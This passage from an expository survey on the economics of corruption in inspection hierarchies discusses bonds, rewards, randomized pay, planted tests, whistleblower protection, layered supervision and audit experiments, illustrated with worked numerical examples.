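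A bond that deters a single bribe may not deter several, because the inspector can lose it only once. An inspector who takes ten bribes of 84 at the same time gains 740 compared with honest reporting. The chance that at least one is discovered is 65%, so the expected loss on a bond of 750 is only about 490. To deter all ten, the bond would have to be about 1,140. Few new inspectors could pay that, and a principal holding such a large bond would be tempted to accuse an honest inspector to keep it.

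Becker and Stigler's other method is to let enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim. An inspector who kept the whole fine would have no reason to accept a bribe, but would profit from fining the innocent. Wages and bonds don't create that temptation, because they don't depend on how many violations the inspector reports.

### When the inspector can invent findings

Tirole's reward of 32 works because the inspector has to produce proof. With soft information, the inspector and contractor can choose whichever report earns them the most money together, regardless of the truth, and a principal who knows this learns nothing from the report. Tirole's pessimism is hard to reconcile with practice, since employers routinely rely on soft reports. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, mention a survey of car dealerships in which 23% of managers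 had incentive pay that depended on a subjective appraisal.

Sandeep Baliga replied to Tirole in 1999 with a mechanism that makes soft information as useful as hard information, at least in one equilibrium of a later version of Tirole's model. Khalil and colleagues say the agent's right to quit is important here. In the contractor example, suppose the inspector falsely reports low costs to earn the reward of 32. A high-cost contractor would refuse the resulting terms because it would lose 72 under them. If the government pays the reward only when the contractor accepts, the inspector gains nothing by lying.

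This check requires an inspectee who can refuse to take part, as a contractor can by turning down an order. It therefore doesn't work for traffic stops, which drivers can't decline. Baliga's mechanism also relies on bribes being worth less to the recipient than to the payer, as Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) note in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues derive that loss rather than assume it. Their inspector has an imperfect signal of the firm's costs, so it proposes a side contract without knowing how much the firm stands to gain. If the inspector tries to take a large share, the deal will sometimes fail to get the most out of the principal. These failures make collusion easier to prevent, and the inspector's soft information becomes useful again. With a risk-neutral inspector, the principal does as well as if it saw the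 signal itself.

A better-informed inspector can be less useful. A signal no better than a coin toss is worthless, but an inspector who knows the firm's costs exactly can propose a perfect side contract, and the inspector and the firm then act as a single party with one secret to keep from the principal. The inspector is most valuable somewhere in between. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues derive this with only two possible costs and two possible signals, so it is weak support for hiring ignorant inspectors. It suggests, though, that close knowledge of a firm has a drawback when reports are matters of opinion.

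Angelucci and Russo find that the timing of the inspection also matters. If the inspector arrives after the agent has finished the work, the report can't change how hard the agent worked, so the inspector makes the most profitable deal available and the report is useless. An inspector who arrives before the work starts can promise to treat the agent fairly. The principal pays both of them a bonus if the project succeeds, which gives the inspector a reason to make that promise, because an agent who expects extortion won't bother to work. This requires a public sign of success and an inspector who can be relied on to keep a promise.

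### Bribery or extortion

The reward of 65 in the running example can backfire if the inspector can invent violations. An inspector would earn 65 by falsely accusing an innocent inspectee, who would pay up to 100 to avoid the fine. If they agree on the midpoint and nobody exposes the deal, the innocent inspectee pays 82.5, compared with 100 for a violator. Complying therefore saves only 17.5 per inspection, less than the 20 gained from a violation, so violating is profitable at any rate of inspection.

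If the principal pays no reward, the inspector gains nothing from a false accusation, so the threat of one is not credible and innocent inspectees pay nothing. Violators bribe the inspector at an average cost of 67.5, including the risk of exposure, so inspecting about 30% of the time is enough to deter them. In this example, tolerating bribery works, but using rewards to eliminate it does not.

Khalil and colleagues reach the same ranking in a more general model, where bribery may be worth tolerating but extortion never is. In their model, a supervisor needs a worker's help to forge proof of the worker's effort. Suppose such proof earns the worker 40 more than an inconclusive report does. To stop the two from forging it, the employer must pay the supervisor at least 32 more for an inconclusive report than for proof, but a supervisor with genuine proof can then extort the worker by threatening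 to hide it. The employer can prevent both abuses only by paying the worker the same with or without proof, which gives up much of the benefit of supervision.

If the employer instead pays the supervisor the same for every report, the supervisor has no reason to hide genuine proof of effort, but will sell forged proof. A worker who shirked always has to buy it, while one who made an effort has to buy it only when the supervisor finds no genuine proof. If forged proof costs 20 and the supervisor finds genuine proof half the time, making the effort saves the worker 10 on average, so the bribe acts as a penalty for shirking.

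The penalty is larger when the worker bargains poorly. If the supervisor can charge the full 40, the worker saves 20 by making an effort. Khalil and colleagues find that extortion is a less serious problem when agents have little bargaining power, because larger bribes deter more and the principal can offer smaller rewards. It is also less serious when agents have good alternatives elsewhere.

In Khalil and colleagues' model, the supervisor gathers evidence without effort. This matters if the principal withdraws rewards, because a real inspector who earns nothing for finding violations may stop looking, or look only for people who will pay. Harder evidence is a better solution where it is available, because Khalil and colleagues find that the principal should deter bribery when the information is hard. They cite a study suggesting that red-light cameras help prevent traffic stops in which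 officers extort drivers on racial grounds.

### When some collusion is cheaper

The rule that the best contract prevents all collusion also has exceptions in other models. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies two agents working as a team under a supervisor who may be incompetent, in which case the supervisor sees a random result. If the contract gives both agents good reason to work, a finding that both shirked must be a mistake, and punishing them for it makes working less attractive. Letting the supervisor and agents collude to report that both worked corrects the mistake. Allowing this collusion is best only when supervision is moderately reliable, and it has no advantage when there is just one agent.

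Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée's 1996 paper, *On the Optimality of Allowing Collusion*, relies on some inspectors being honest without any reward. The principal can't tell which ones, so it has to give every inspector the reward meant for the dishonest. In Che and colleagues' summary, allowing collusion is cheaper when a large proportion of inspectors are honest.

In the contractor example, preventing all collusion lets the government keep 8 of the 40 each time an inspector finds proof of low costs. If it pays no reward, it keeps all 40 when the inspector is honest and nothing otherwise. Paying no reward is therefore better when more than a fifth of inspectors are honest. If nine in ten are, the government keeps 36 on average instead of 8. But paying no reward is risky if honesty is not a fixed trait, because honest inspectors may become corrupt after years of watching colleagues profit.

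The calculation also changes when a false report harms people outside the contract. Suppose the inspector checks a bridge for safety, and each suppressed finding costs the public 360 on top of the 40. Rewarding every honest report then preserves 368 of the 400, and paying no reward is better only if more than 92% of inspectors are honest.

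## Can distrust between briber and inspector replace higher pay?

The rewards and premiums in the previous section stop bribery by outbidding the inspectee. Making the inspector and inspectee distrust each other may be cheaper, because they have to agree on a bribe in secret and no court will enforce their deal. Economists have proposed several ways to do this, but the evidence for most of them is limited.

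### Secret pay

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) suggest paying inspectors different amounts and hiding each one's pay from the people they inspect. Their inspectors get no reward for reports, but lose their jobs if a false one is discovered. Suppose again that a violation earns the violator 20, the fine is 100 and one false report in ten is discovered. For simplicity, assume also that the inspector sees every violation, and that a successful briber faces no later punishment because the evidence is gone.

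If every inspector earns 200 more than they could elsewhere, a bribe has to exceed 20 to cover the risk of losing that money, which wipes out the gain from the violation. If only one inspector in five earns the extra 200, a violator who offers just over 20 can still bribe anyone, but makes no profit. An offer of almost nothing succeeds four times in five, but the remaining time the inspector refuses and the violator pays 100, an average penalty of 20 per violation. Neither offer makes the violation profitable, and the average extra pay has fallen from 200 to 40.

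Using more than two pay levels would increase the savings. In the cheapest scheme, four-fifths of inspectors still get nothing extra and the rest get various amounts up to 200, so the average across all inspectors is about 21.5. The savings come from the gap between the fine and the gain, since a violator whose bribe is refused pays a fine five times the gain from the violation. Ortner and Chassang calculate that random pay saves more than half whenever the fine is at least twice the gain.

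The scheme deters violations, but it leaves most inspectors willing to take a bribe. This is a problem if inspectors sometimes find evidence against people who complied, because offering a small bribe is then worth the risk.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors care only about money. Some dislike taking bribes more than others, so violators already have to guess how large a bribe an inspector will accept. Random pay still helps if mild reluctance is more common than strong reluctance. If strong reluctance is more common, random pay backfires, because cutting one inspector's pay increases the chance that a bribe succeeds by more than raising another's reduces it. As a rough test, Ortner and Chassang suggest that some variation in pay will help if violators' best bribe under equal pay is no more than half the fine.

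They have no experiment, and their closest real case is Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The contractors misjudged whom they were dealing with, as the model predicts, but the threat of arrest is a much stronger deterrent than the risk that an inspector will refuse.

A department could test the idea on itself, but the total number of reported violations is a poor measure because it falls both when there are fewer violations and when more inspectors take bribes. If pay already varies, the department can compare inspectors instead. If the best- and worst-paid inspectors together report more violations than middle-paid colleagues with the same average pay, moving a few people from the middle of the pay range to the extremes should reduce violations.

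Each inspector's pay must stay secret. If violators could see payslips, they would pay 20 to one inspector in five and almost nothing to the others, and keep 16 of the 20 on average. Someone who deals with the same inspector for years may learn that inspector's pay by trial and error. The principal also has to vary pay as promised, although it could save money by quietly paying everyone the low rate. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first, or varying how often the principal rechecks each inspector's work instead of varying pay. Rechecks look more practical, since an honest inspector loses nothing from them and unequal pay for the same job would cause resentment.

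### Secret cards

In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) make both parties uncertain about who will be paid if the auditor reports. For example, a developer will make £10 million from a hotel unless an auditor reports evidence that it would harm wildlife. A reward of £10.1 million would keep the auditor honest. Instead, the regulator secretly sends the developer and the auditor each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports the evidence, the regulator reveals both numbers and pays £10.1 million to whoever has at least twice the other's number. Half the time, neither number is large enough, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

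Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and taking £5 million each. Anyone holding a 1 refuses, because their even chance of winning the prize is worth £5.05 million. So does anyone with a number above about 0.99. A person with 0.99 can then infer that a willing partner has no more than 0.99 either, so their chance of winning is again even and they do better by refusing. The same reasoning rules out the next-highest numbers, and so on until nobody will deal.

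A criminal go-between who collected both numbers could defeat this version, so the final version also makes the winning margin random. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that no scheme for two people can block every such deal for less, and that the cost falls further if more people have to agree to stay silent. With four people, the cost is a quarter of the stake.

Without a reward, the pair in the running example gain 65 by hiding a violation, so the average cost would be about 32.5. Half of that goes to the violator, which reduces the cost of being reported from 100 to about 84. The principal can limit this reduction by improving the inspector's odds. In the hotel example, cutting the developer's average winnings from £2.5 million to £2.1 million raises the total cost by only 1%.

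The scheme depends on long chains of reasoning. With a prize of £10.1 million, players need about 70 rounds of reasoning to rule out just the top half of the numbers, and the subjects in Spengler's experiment struggled with a much simpler game. With a prize of £12 million, they would need only four rounds, but the prize would cost £6 million on average. The regulator also has to hand out fake cards, so that nobody can prove which number they hold, and whoever runs the draw must be honest. People who expect to meet again may prefer a reputation for being willing to deal, because refusing a bribe gains them so little. Stapenhurst and Clausen also assume that nobody uses violence.

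### Secret tests

Both schemes assume the inspector has already found something. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to make an inspector look. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check the till against the bills each night. If she pays a bonus for mismatches, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to look.

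Rahman proposes that Ann take money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay, and once he has counted it, he gets paid for reporting truthfully.

In the two-by-two game, a visit costs the inspector 5, so with a reward of 50 the inspector is willing to visit only if at least a tenth of rounds contain a violation. The principal can plant those violations instead of waiting for real ones. If one case in ten is a test, a reward of 50 for spotting it and about 5.6 for correctly reporting a clean case are just enough to make a visit worthwhile. If only one case in a hundred is a test, the reward for spotting it has to be 500.

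Real organisations use similar tests. Rahman notes that US airport security adds images of bombs to the X-ray screens its inspectors watch, and that police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand in the full amount.

These tests work better against laziness than against bribery. An inspectee who offers a bribe reveals that the violation is real, and on Ann's terms the inspector then gets paid for reporting nothing. Testers can reduce this problem by offering bribes themselves. Some police forces have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money.

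Leaks are another weakness. In Rahman's main model, the principal secretly tells a worker when to shirk and pays the monitor for correctly reporting whether the worker did. The worker can tell the monitor what the instructions were, and Rahman accepts that the contract is not collusion-proof. Staging the test without the inspectee's help, as Ann does, is safer, but inspectors may learn to recognise tests and ignore everything else. Ann could also avoid paying Bob by lying about whether she took the money, so she needs a record that she can't change afterwards.

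### Immunity for people who pay bribes

The law can also turn the parties against each other after the bribe is paid. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, considers what he calls harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Indian law punished both sides, so both had a reason to keep quiet. Basu, then the finance ministry's chief economic adviser, proposed doubling the official's fine, removing the citizen's and returning the bribe to the citizen. Citizens would then gain by keeping evidence and reporting the official, and an official who expected this would not ask for a bribe.

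In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2013), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea on 360 students in Hyderabad, half playing officials and half citizens. If the official provided a service without a bribe, each player earned 500 rupees. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200. A citizen who refused was left with 50, so most paid, and then chose whether to report the bribe. The chance of detection was 5% if the citizen kept quiet and 40% if the citizen reported it. Under the ordinary rules, both players paid a fine of 250 if the bribe was detected. With immunity, only the official paid the same fine, and the citizen got the bribe back.

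Immunity raised the share of decisions in which citizens chose to pay and report from 25% to 59%. The number of officials demanding a bribe fell from 17 of 45 to 11 of 45, which is weak evidence on its own. The citizens' choices are stronger evidence, because they made demanding a bribe of any size less profitable on average than being honest.

This advantage disappeared when officials who escaped conviction could retaliate by spending 50 to take 150 from the citizen. The number demanding bribes rose back to 17, and 44% of officials chose to retaliate. In a fourth group, where officials could retaliate and citizens got no refund, only 12 demanded bribes. It is hard to see why a weaker scheme would deter more officials, so this is probably noise. Abbink and colleagues conclude that immunity needs to be combined with other protections, such as anonymity for people who report.

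The argument changes when the bribe is collusive and the giver gains from it. In the running example, a violator who reports the bribe recovers 57.5 but then owes the fine of 100, so staying silent is better. Extending immunity to the violation would give the violator a reason to report, but anyone who found an inspector willing to take a bribe could then escape all punishment. Basu opposes full immunity in such cases, although he favours a much heavier penalty for the official. Engel, Goerg and Yu found more corrupt deals in their experiment when bribers faced lighter punishment.

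Courts may find it difficult to tell the two kinds of bribe apart, and Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, complains that Basu does not explain how judges would do it. Basu expects less effect on people who bribe officials regularly, since they would lose their reputation for discretion by reporting a bribe, and he warns that officials could face blackmail and false charges. Citizens also have to trust the promise of immunity. India's 1988 anti-corruption law already gave bribe-givers some protection, but a later ruling limited it to those who paid unwillingly and to trap the official, which would leave few people willing to confess.

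### Whistleblowers

A principal can also pay a third person to report the deal. US programmes give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines or the money recovered, according to FREE Policy Briefs. It lists several studies finding that such rewards uncover and deter wrongdoing. In the running example, 30% of the fine would be 30, less than half the 65 needed to keep the inspector honest. But if five employees knew about the violation and each could claim 30, buying their silence would cost 150, more than the fine.

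Threatening people who might complain may be cheaper than paying them to keep quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider a regulator that investigates only when someone complains. The target of an investigation therefore knows that someone talked, and can guess who if only one or two people knew about the wrongdoing. This lets the target threaten severe retaliation if an investigation happens. If the threat works, nobody complains, and the target never has to carry it out.

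Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose investigating some people without a complaint. An informant can then plausibly deny having talked, and the target would sometimes have to carry out a costly threat against someone who had kept quiet. The regulator may also do best to ignore some complaints, which lets it conduct fewer random investigations while still protecting informants. With the payoffs in their illustration, the best policy is to investigate about 50% of people who are reported and 5% of the rest.

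A change in British accounting oversight fits this explanation. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began to review a number of companies every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that companies' own auditors may have felt safer complaining, but they call this an anecdote and accept that there are other explanations.

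The same cover protects malicious informants, and larger rewards would attract more of them. Random investigations also burden honest people, which makes honesty less worthwhile. A fall in complaints doesn't prove that corruption has fallen, since the informants may just be frightened. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first finding a ratio between the two investigation rates at which people are willing to complain, then raising both rates in proportion. In their model, this doesn't affect anyone's willingness to report, so a change in the number of complaints means corruption has fallen by at least as much.

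Leaks can still expose an informant, and a regulator will find it hard to justify ignoring credible complaints while investigating people nobody has accused. One remedy is to build the randomness into the complaint form. The informant privately chooses between a lottery with a 50% chance of triggering an investigation and one with a 5% chance. The regulator records only the result, so it cannot leak which lottery the informant chose.

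## Does a second layer of inspectors solve the problem or repeat it?

In the running example, one bribe in ten is discovered, and the inspector and inspectee then receive the full penalty. But someone has to find and report the bribe, and that person may be open to bribery too.

An exposed bribe costs the pair a total of 350, made up of the fine of 100 and penalties of 50 and 200. Hiding the violation saves them 90 after subtracting the reward the inspector gives up, so an exposure rate of about 0.26 (90/350) was enough to stop bribery as long as whoever found the bribe was honest.

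Suppose the superior who finds the bribe earns nothing for reporting it, and nobody watches the superior. The inspector and the violator would together pay up to 350 for silence, and the superior would accept any amount, so with equal bargaining power they settle on 175. Being found out now costs the pair half as much, so the exposure rate needed to stop the original bribe doubles to about 0.51. If the exposure rate stays at one in ten, a violator's expected cost per inspection drops from 72.5 to about 64.

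Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra write in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (1992) that earlier models of bribery left out this problem. An auditor negotiating a bribe has to allow for the chance of being caught and then negotiating another bribe, this time as the one paying. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, incentives and collusion in a model of enforcement*, builds on their model and also finds that a corrupt superior settles for half of the officer's penalty.

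The superior may also have a superior. The table extends the example to higher levels, assuming that every superior who takes a bribe risks a penalty of 200 and that everyone caught so far bargains as a single party with the next superior.

| Who finds the bribe | Expected cost to the pair | Exposure rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| An honest superior | 350 | 0.26 |
| A superior who is honest half the time | 262.5 | 0.34 |
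| A bribable superior, with an honest third layer that catches one in ten | 202.5 | 0.44 |
| A bribable superior, under an endless chain of bribable superiors who each catch one in ten | 190 | 0.47 |
| A bribable superior whom nobody watches | 175 | 0.51 |

Adding infinitely many layers raises the cost of being found out by only 15, because each new layer has a one-in-ten chance of affecting the layer below, and bargaining then halves the effect. Honesty matters much more in the layer directly above the inspector than two layers up.

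### The regress argument

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture in economics, contrasts this with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's pessimism becomes an argument in five steps:

1. An inspector who can profit from a false report, and has nothing to fear, will make one.
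2. Only another inspector can give the first one something to fear.
3. That other inspector can also profit from false reports.
4. The supply of inspectors runs out, so whoever is at the top has nothing to fear.
5. A superior who takes bribes is no threat to the people below.

If all of this is true, the top level is corrupt, so the next level down has nothing to fear, and the corruption spreads to the bottom.

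The claim that a corrupt superior is no threat is the easiest to attack, and economists disagree about it. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, accept that a second supervisor whom nobody monitors will collude and become useless to the principal. In Mishra's model, a corrupt superior still makes bribes less attractive to the officer below. Which result holds depends on bargaining power. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the briber makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. In the running example, an unrewarded superior would then settle for a bribe of almost nothing, so exposure would cost the pair almost nothing and the regress argument would be right. If the superior sets the bribe instead, it is 350, and a corrupt superior deters the pair as effectively as an honest one would.

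Hurwicz disputes the other steps. Some people refuse bribes even when nobody is watching, and he uses the term "intervenors" for those among them who also have the power or standing to influence others. Well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from this group. Some checks need no human guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching both guard 3 and the treasure.

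Hurwicz says a circle of guards who watch each other works if being watched is enough to make a guard truthful, but that is the point in dispute. Three guards who trust each other can share the treasure, so the circle works only if each guard has some reason to turn the others in.

### An honest top level

Most formal models of tax inspection end the regress by assuming an incorruptible office at the top. The question is then how often that office has to act. Vasin and Navidi (2003), in *Optimal Tax Inspection Strategy*, work out the rates of primary and secondary audits that maximise net tax revenue and compare different strategies for hiring the inspectors.

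A later model in this line, from Kumacheva's *The Strategy of Tax Control in Conditions of Possible Mistakes and Corruption*, has simple formulas. Suppose the tax rate is 20% and a taxpayer hides an income of 100. If an audit uncovers it, the taxpayer owes 20 in tax and a penalty of 30. If inspectors are honest, an audit rate of 20/50, or 40%, is enough to make evasion unprofitable. If inspectors are corrupt, the administration repeats some of the audits itself and fines an inspector 200 for concealing evasion. A bribe saves the taxpayer 50, while exposure costs the taxpayer and inspector 250 together, so the administration has to repeat 50/250, or a fifth, of the audits. This means 8% of taxpayers face a second audit.

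A higher fine on inspectors reduces the number of second audits needed. With a fine of 400, the administration has to repeat only 11% of audits instead of 20%. If the penalty on taxpayers rises from 30 to 80, an audit rate of 20% is enough, but the administration has to repeat a third of those audits because an evader will offer a larger bribe.

If the two layers of audits would together cost more than the tax they protect, the administration does best to audit nobody, and taxpayers then declare nothing.

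The formulas hold only if the people who repeat the audits are honest. If they accept bribes worth half of what exposure would cost, as in the running example, the administration needs to repeat 40% of the audits instead of 20%. Honest inspectors who overlook an evasion are also fined, because in Kumacheva's model the administration can't tell a bribe from a mistake. An honest inspector who misses one evasion in ten would pay an average of 4 in fines for each such evader audited, and would presumably want higher pay in return.

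A principal may also know roughly what proportion of its inspectors are honest, which saves money because the briber cannot tell whether the superior will be an honest one. In the running example, the exposure rate needed falls from 0.51 to 0.34 when half of the superiors are honest, and to 0.27 when nine in ten are. But a principal who overestimates the proportion will set the rate too low, and bribery will be profitable again.

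### Rewards, careers and voters

The principal can also pay the superior for reporting. If the reward is 100, the superior will not accept a bribe below 100, so the price of silence rises from 175 to 225 and the exposure rate needed falls to 0.40. The superior still takes the bribe, so the principal never pays the reward. A reward of 340 raises the price of silence to 345 and brings the exposure rate needed almost back to 0.26.

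If the reward were above 350, the superior would report every bribe, but all three could then profit by staging one. With a reward of 400, for example, they could arrange a bribe, let the superior discover it, and share the 50 left after the penalties. Kofman and Lawarrée cap the rewards in their model to rule out a similar fraud. A large reward also gives a superior who can invent evidence a reason to accuse honest inspectors.

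The prospect of career advancement can motivate officials to expose corruption, just as a cash reward can. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to the arrest and prosecution of the corrupt members. These officials had not been elected, but many had ambitions, and the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Their self-interest was enough to stop the bribery, but it might not have been if the bribes had reached them first or if a scandal would have damaged them.

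Hurwicz's main answer to Juvenal's question of who guards the guards is voters. If the supervisors of corrupt inspectors hold elected office, citizens can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the inspectors. Voters do not need guards of their own because they suffer the harm themselves, and bribing most of them would be expensive. But most voters never see an inspection, so they depend on someone to tell them what happened, and that person may also be open to a bribe.

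Mishra discusses a remedy that relies less on reports, in which the principal pays inspectors according to the overall level of violations. A regulator may be able to measure the total pollution from two factories without knowing which is responsible. An inspector whose pay falls as the total rises has a reason to become known as diligent and honest, since that reputation deters pollution. Under an ordinary reward for each violation, the inspector would rather seem lazy and corrupt, because more violations mean more income. But the new scheme invites extortion. If only one factory pollutes, the inspector can demand money from the clean one in return for a truthful report, unless that factory can prove it is clean.

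### How many people can one superior watch?

The exposure rate also limits the size of a team. Suppose a superior can re-examine 100 cases a year and always recognises a bribe. An honest superior can then cover about 390 cases in which an inspector has found a violation, but a bribable one can cover only about 195, so the principal needs twice as many superiors if they are bribable.

Bac (1996), in *Corruption, Supervision, and the Structure of Hierarchies*, models this limit and distinguishes bribes paid by outsiders from "internal corruption", in which members of the organisation agree not to hold each other accountable. The prospect of internal corruption and the cost of monitoring both limit the number of subordinates in the hierarchy that minimises corruption. The best design may therefore be several independent segments instead of one large pyramid.

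Corruption also varies with rank. Bac finds that when everyone in a chain has the same incentives, people in the middle take the fewest bribes from outsiders, but internal corruption has more scope in the upper part of the chain than in the lower. A principal who looks only for bribes from outsiders could therefore miss internal corruption near the top.

A companion paper, *Corruption and Supervision Costs in Hierarchies* (Bac, 1996), is more pessimistic. Bac looks for the cheapest way to arrange three people so that corruption stays at a chosen level. Fairly flat arrangements have an advantage because one person can monitor several others at a lower cost per head. But collusion may make full corruption the only attainable level. Rearranging the same three people then does not help, and the principal has to change something else, such as the penalties or the people.

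### Two inspectors side by side

A principal with two inspectors can put one above the other or have both examine the inspectee. Mishra compares the two arrangements, assuming that the inspectors choose how hard to look and that either will take a bribe if it pays.

In one of Mishra's examples, a violation is worth 15, the fine is 16, and an officer earns 8 for reporting a violator. A superior who catches an officer taking a bribe can impose a penalty of 20, but settles for 10. The table adds the assumption that an officer must spend 4 on effort to be certain of catching someone, and proportionally less for a smaller chance.

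| | Stacked (one officer checks the other) | Parallel (both check the inspectee) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of violations | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detected violators from whom the officer takes a bribe | 85% | 0% |
| Total cost of effort | 6.95 | 6.00 |

Parallel officers are honest here because the violator offers the first one a bribe of only 7.5, less than the reward of 8. The offer is low because a violator who bribes one officer has a three-in-four chance of meeting the other and having to pay again. In the stacked arrangement, the officer expects to pay off the superior and passes that cost on to the violator, which brings the bribe to 16, the same as the fine.

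The stacked officers therefore deter more violations even though they are corrupt. Parallel officers duplicate each other's work, and only one of them can earn the reward for a given violator, so violations have to be more common before inspecting is worth the effort. In this example, Mishra prefers parallel officers only if the net social cost of a violation is below about 3.

The ranking changes when penalties on officers are weak. If the penalty falls from 20 to 8 and the reward to 7.5, the superior is no longer worth having. Everyone violates in the stacked arrangement, compared with about 85% in the parallel one. Parallel inspection looks better for a principal who can impose only weak penalties on a corrupt inspector, or who regards corruption as a harm in itself.

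Mishra makes two important assumptions: the parallel officers never collude with each other, and in the stacked arrangement a violator who has bribed the officer goes unpunished even if the superior exposes the deal. A principal could combine the arrangements by having the superior re-examine the inspectee and treating any violation the officer missed as evidence of a bribe. This would give the officer a stronger reason to look carefully but would also punish honest mistakes.

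### Making the inspectors compete

Kofman and Lawarrée look for rewards that make two corruptible auditors police each other. Both learn the truth about the inspectee and report separately. If their reports agree, neither gets a reward or a penalty. If they disagree, the one with evidence gets a reward and the other a penalty.

Suppose the inspectee has 100 at stake, so it can offer each auditor no more than 50. The reward for exposing the other auditor and the penalty for lying are both 60. Each auditor's payoffs are as follows:

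| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie | −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth is better in both columns, so both auditors do it. This is a prisoner's dilemma because the auditors would do better by cooperating with each other, but each gains by betraying the other. Here, the betrayal helps the principal. Nobody earns the reward when both tell the truth, so the only cost is the second auditor's wage. The reward and the penalty each need to be only slightly more than half the stake.

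The scheme fails if the auditors can talk and trust each other, since they get 50 each by lying together and nothing by telling the truth. Kofman and Lawarrée think a government or large company can prevent this by drawing on a large pool of auditors, but they warn that collusion is more likely when the same people interact repeatedly. The scheme also requires hard evidence. If two honest auditors form different opinions of a doubtful valuation, the principal cannot tell which of them deserves a penalty.

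Sending two auditors every time is expensive. One way to save money is to send the second auditor only occasionally and raise the penalty for lying. Such follow-ups are a kind of backcheck, which the Indian state of Gujarat tried with pollution auditors. But in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, random follow-ups by corruptible auditors may fail no matter how large the penalty is.

Suppose the principal sends a follow-up auditor after one in five clean reports, never tells either auditor who came first, and offers a reward of 95. An auditor who expects everyone else to take bribes has no reason to fear the penalty because nobody will expose the lie. Refusing a bribe brings a reward only if an earlier auditor lied. Each auditor will therefore accept a bribe of about 16, and the inspectee can afford to offer 83. It can also be an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, but the auditors and the inspectee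 all prefer the corrupt one.

Telling the auditors their positions does not help either. The follow-up auditor knows there is a lie to expose and demands 95, which the inspectee can still afford. The earlier auditor expects this deal and so will lie for almost nothing.

Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling only some follow-up auditors that they are the follow-up, without letting the inspectee know which ones. An auditor who knows about the earlier lie will refuse a small bribe and report it. The inspectee can't tell which auditors know, so it would have to offer all of them a large bribe to be safe. If half of the follow-up auditors know their position, a reward of 95 and a penalty of just over 805 prevent collusion. The principal can skip four-fifths of the follow-up visits, but the penalty has to be about 16 times as large as when it always sends both auditors.

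The failure of simple random follow-ups depends on the cap on rewards, as Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge. A reward larger than the inspectee's stake would solve the problem. The failure also depends on the auditors expecting each other to be corrupt. Even so, a principal who relies on occasional rechecks should worry about who does them, since a heavy penalty has no effect if nobody will report the offence.

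They suggest applying the idea to the US tax service, where a congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups by senior managers. The law stops tax officials from releasing returns outside the Treasury, so outsiders can hardly audit the officials, and colleagues have to check each other.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), the principal can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but honest. In the running example, suppose an external audit costs 20 and always uncovers a bribe. The principal can keep the internal inspector honest by having the external auditor check just over a quarter of clean reports, at an average cost of about 5 per report. The saving depends entirely on the external auditor being as honest as the model assumes.

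### Dividing what inspectors know

The principal can give each inspector part of the job instead of having two inspectors look at the same thing. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) find that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce their discretion and make collusion easier to prevent.

Their result applies when each regulator proposes a deal that the firm will accept whatever its private circumstances. For example, suppose a firm's secret is worth either 40 or 100. A regulator who knows everything can ask for 100 when the secret is worth that much, but one who has only part of the information must ask for 40 to avoid risking a refusal. The principal then needs a reward of only 40 to match the bribe. According to Kofman and Lawarrée, an earlier version of this work makes the general point that the benefits of a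 secret deal grow more than proportionally with what the inspector knows.

Letting each regulator see only part of a firm also has a drawback for the principal. Regulators may miss violations that are visible only from the whole, and honest regulators lose as much information as corrupt ones.

### Audits from above in Indonesia and Brazil

Field studies have tested whether audits by a higher authority reduce corruption, even where many officials are corrupt. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on road projects in about 600 Indonesian villages. The central government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that their project would be audited for certain, and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

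Olken measured the effect of audits using independent engineers, who dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between this estimate and the village's accounts was the missing money. Knowing that an audit was certain reduced it by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% of spending. Because the measure did not rely on the auditors' reports, a bribed auditor could not have produced this result by writing a lenient one.

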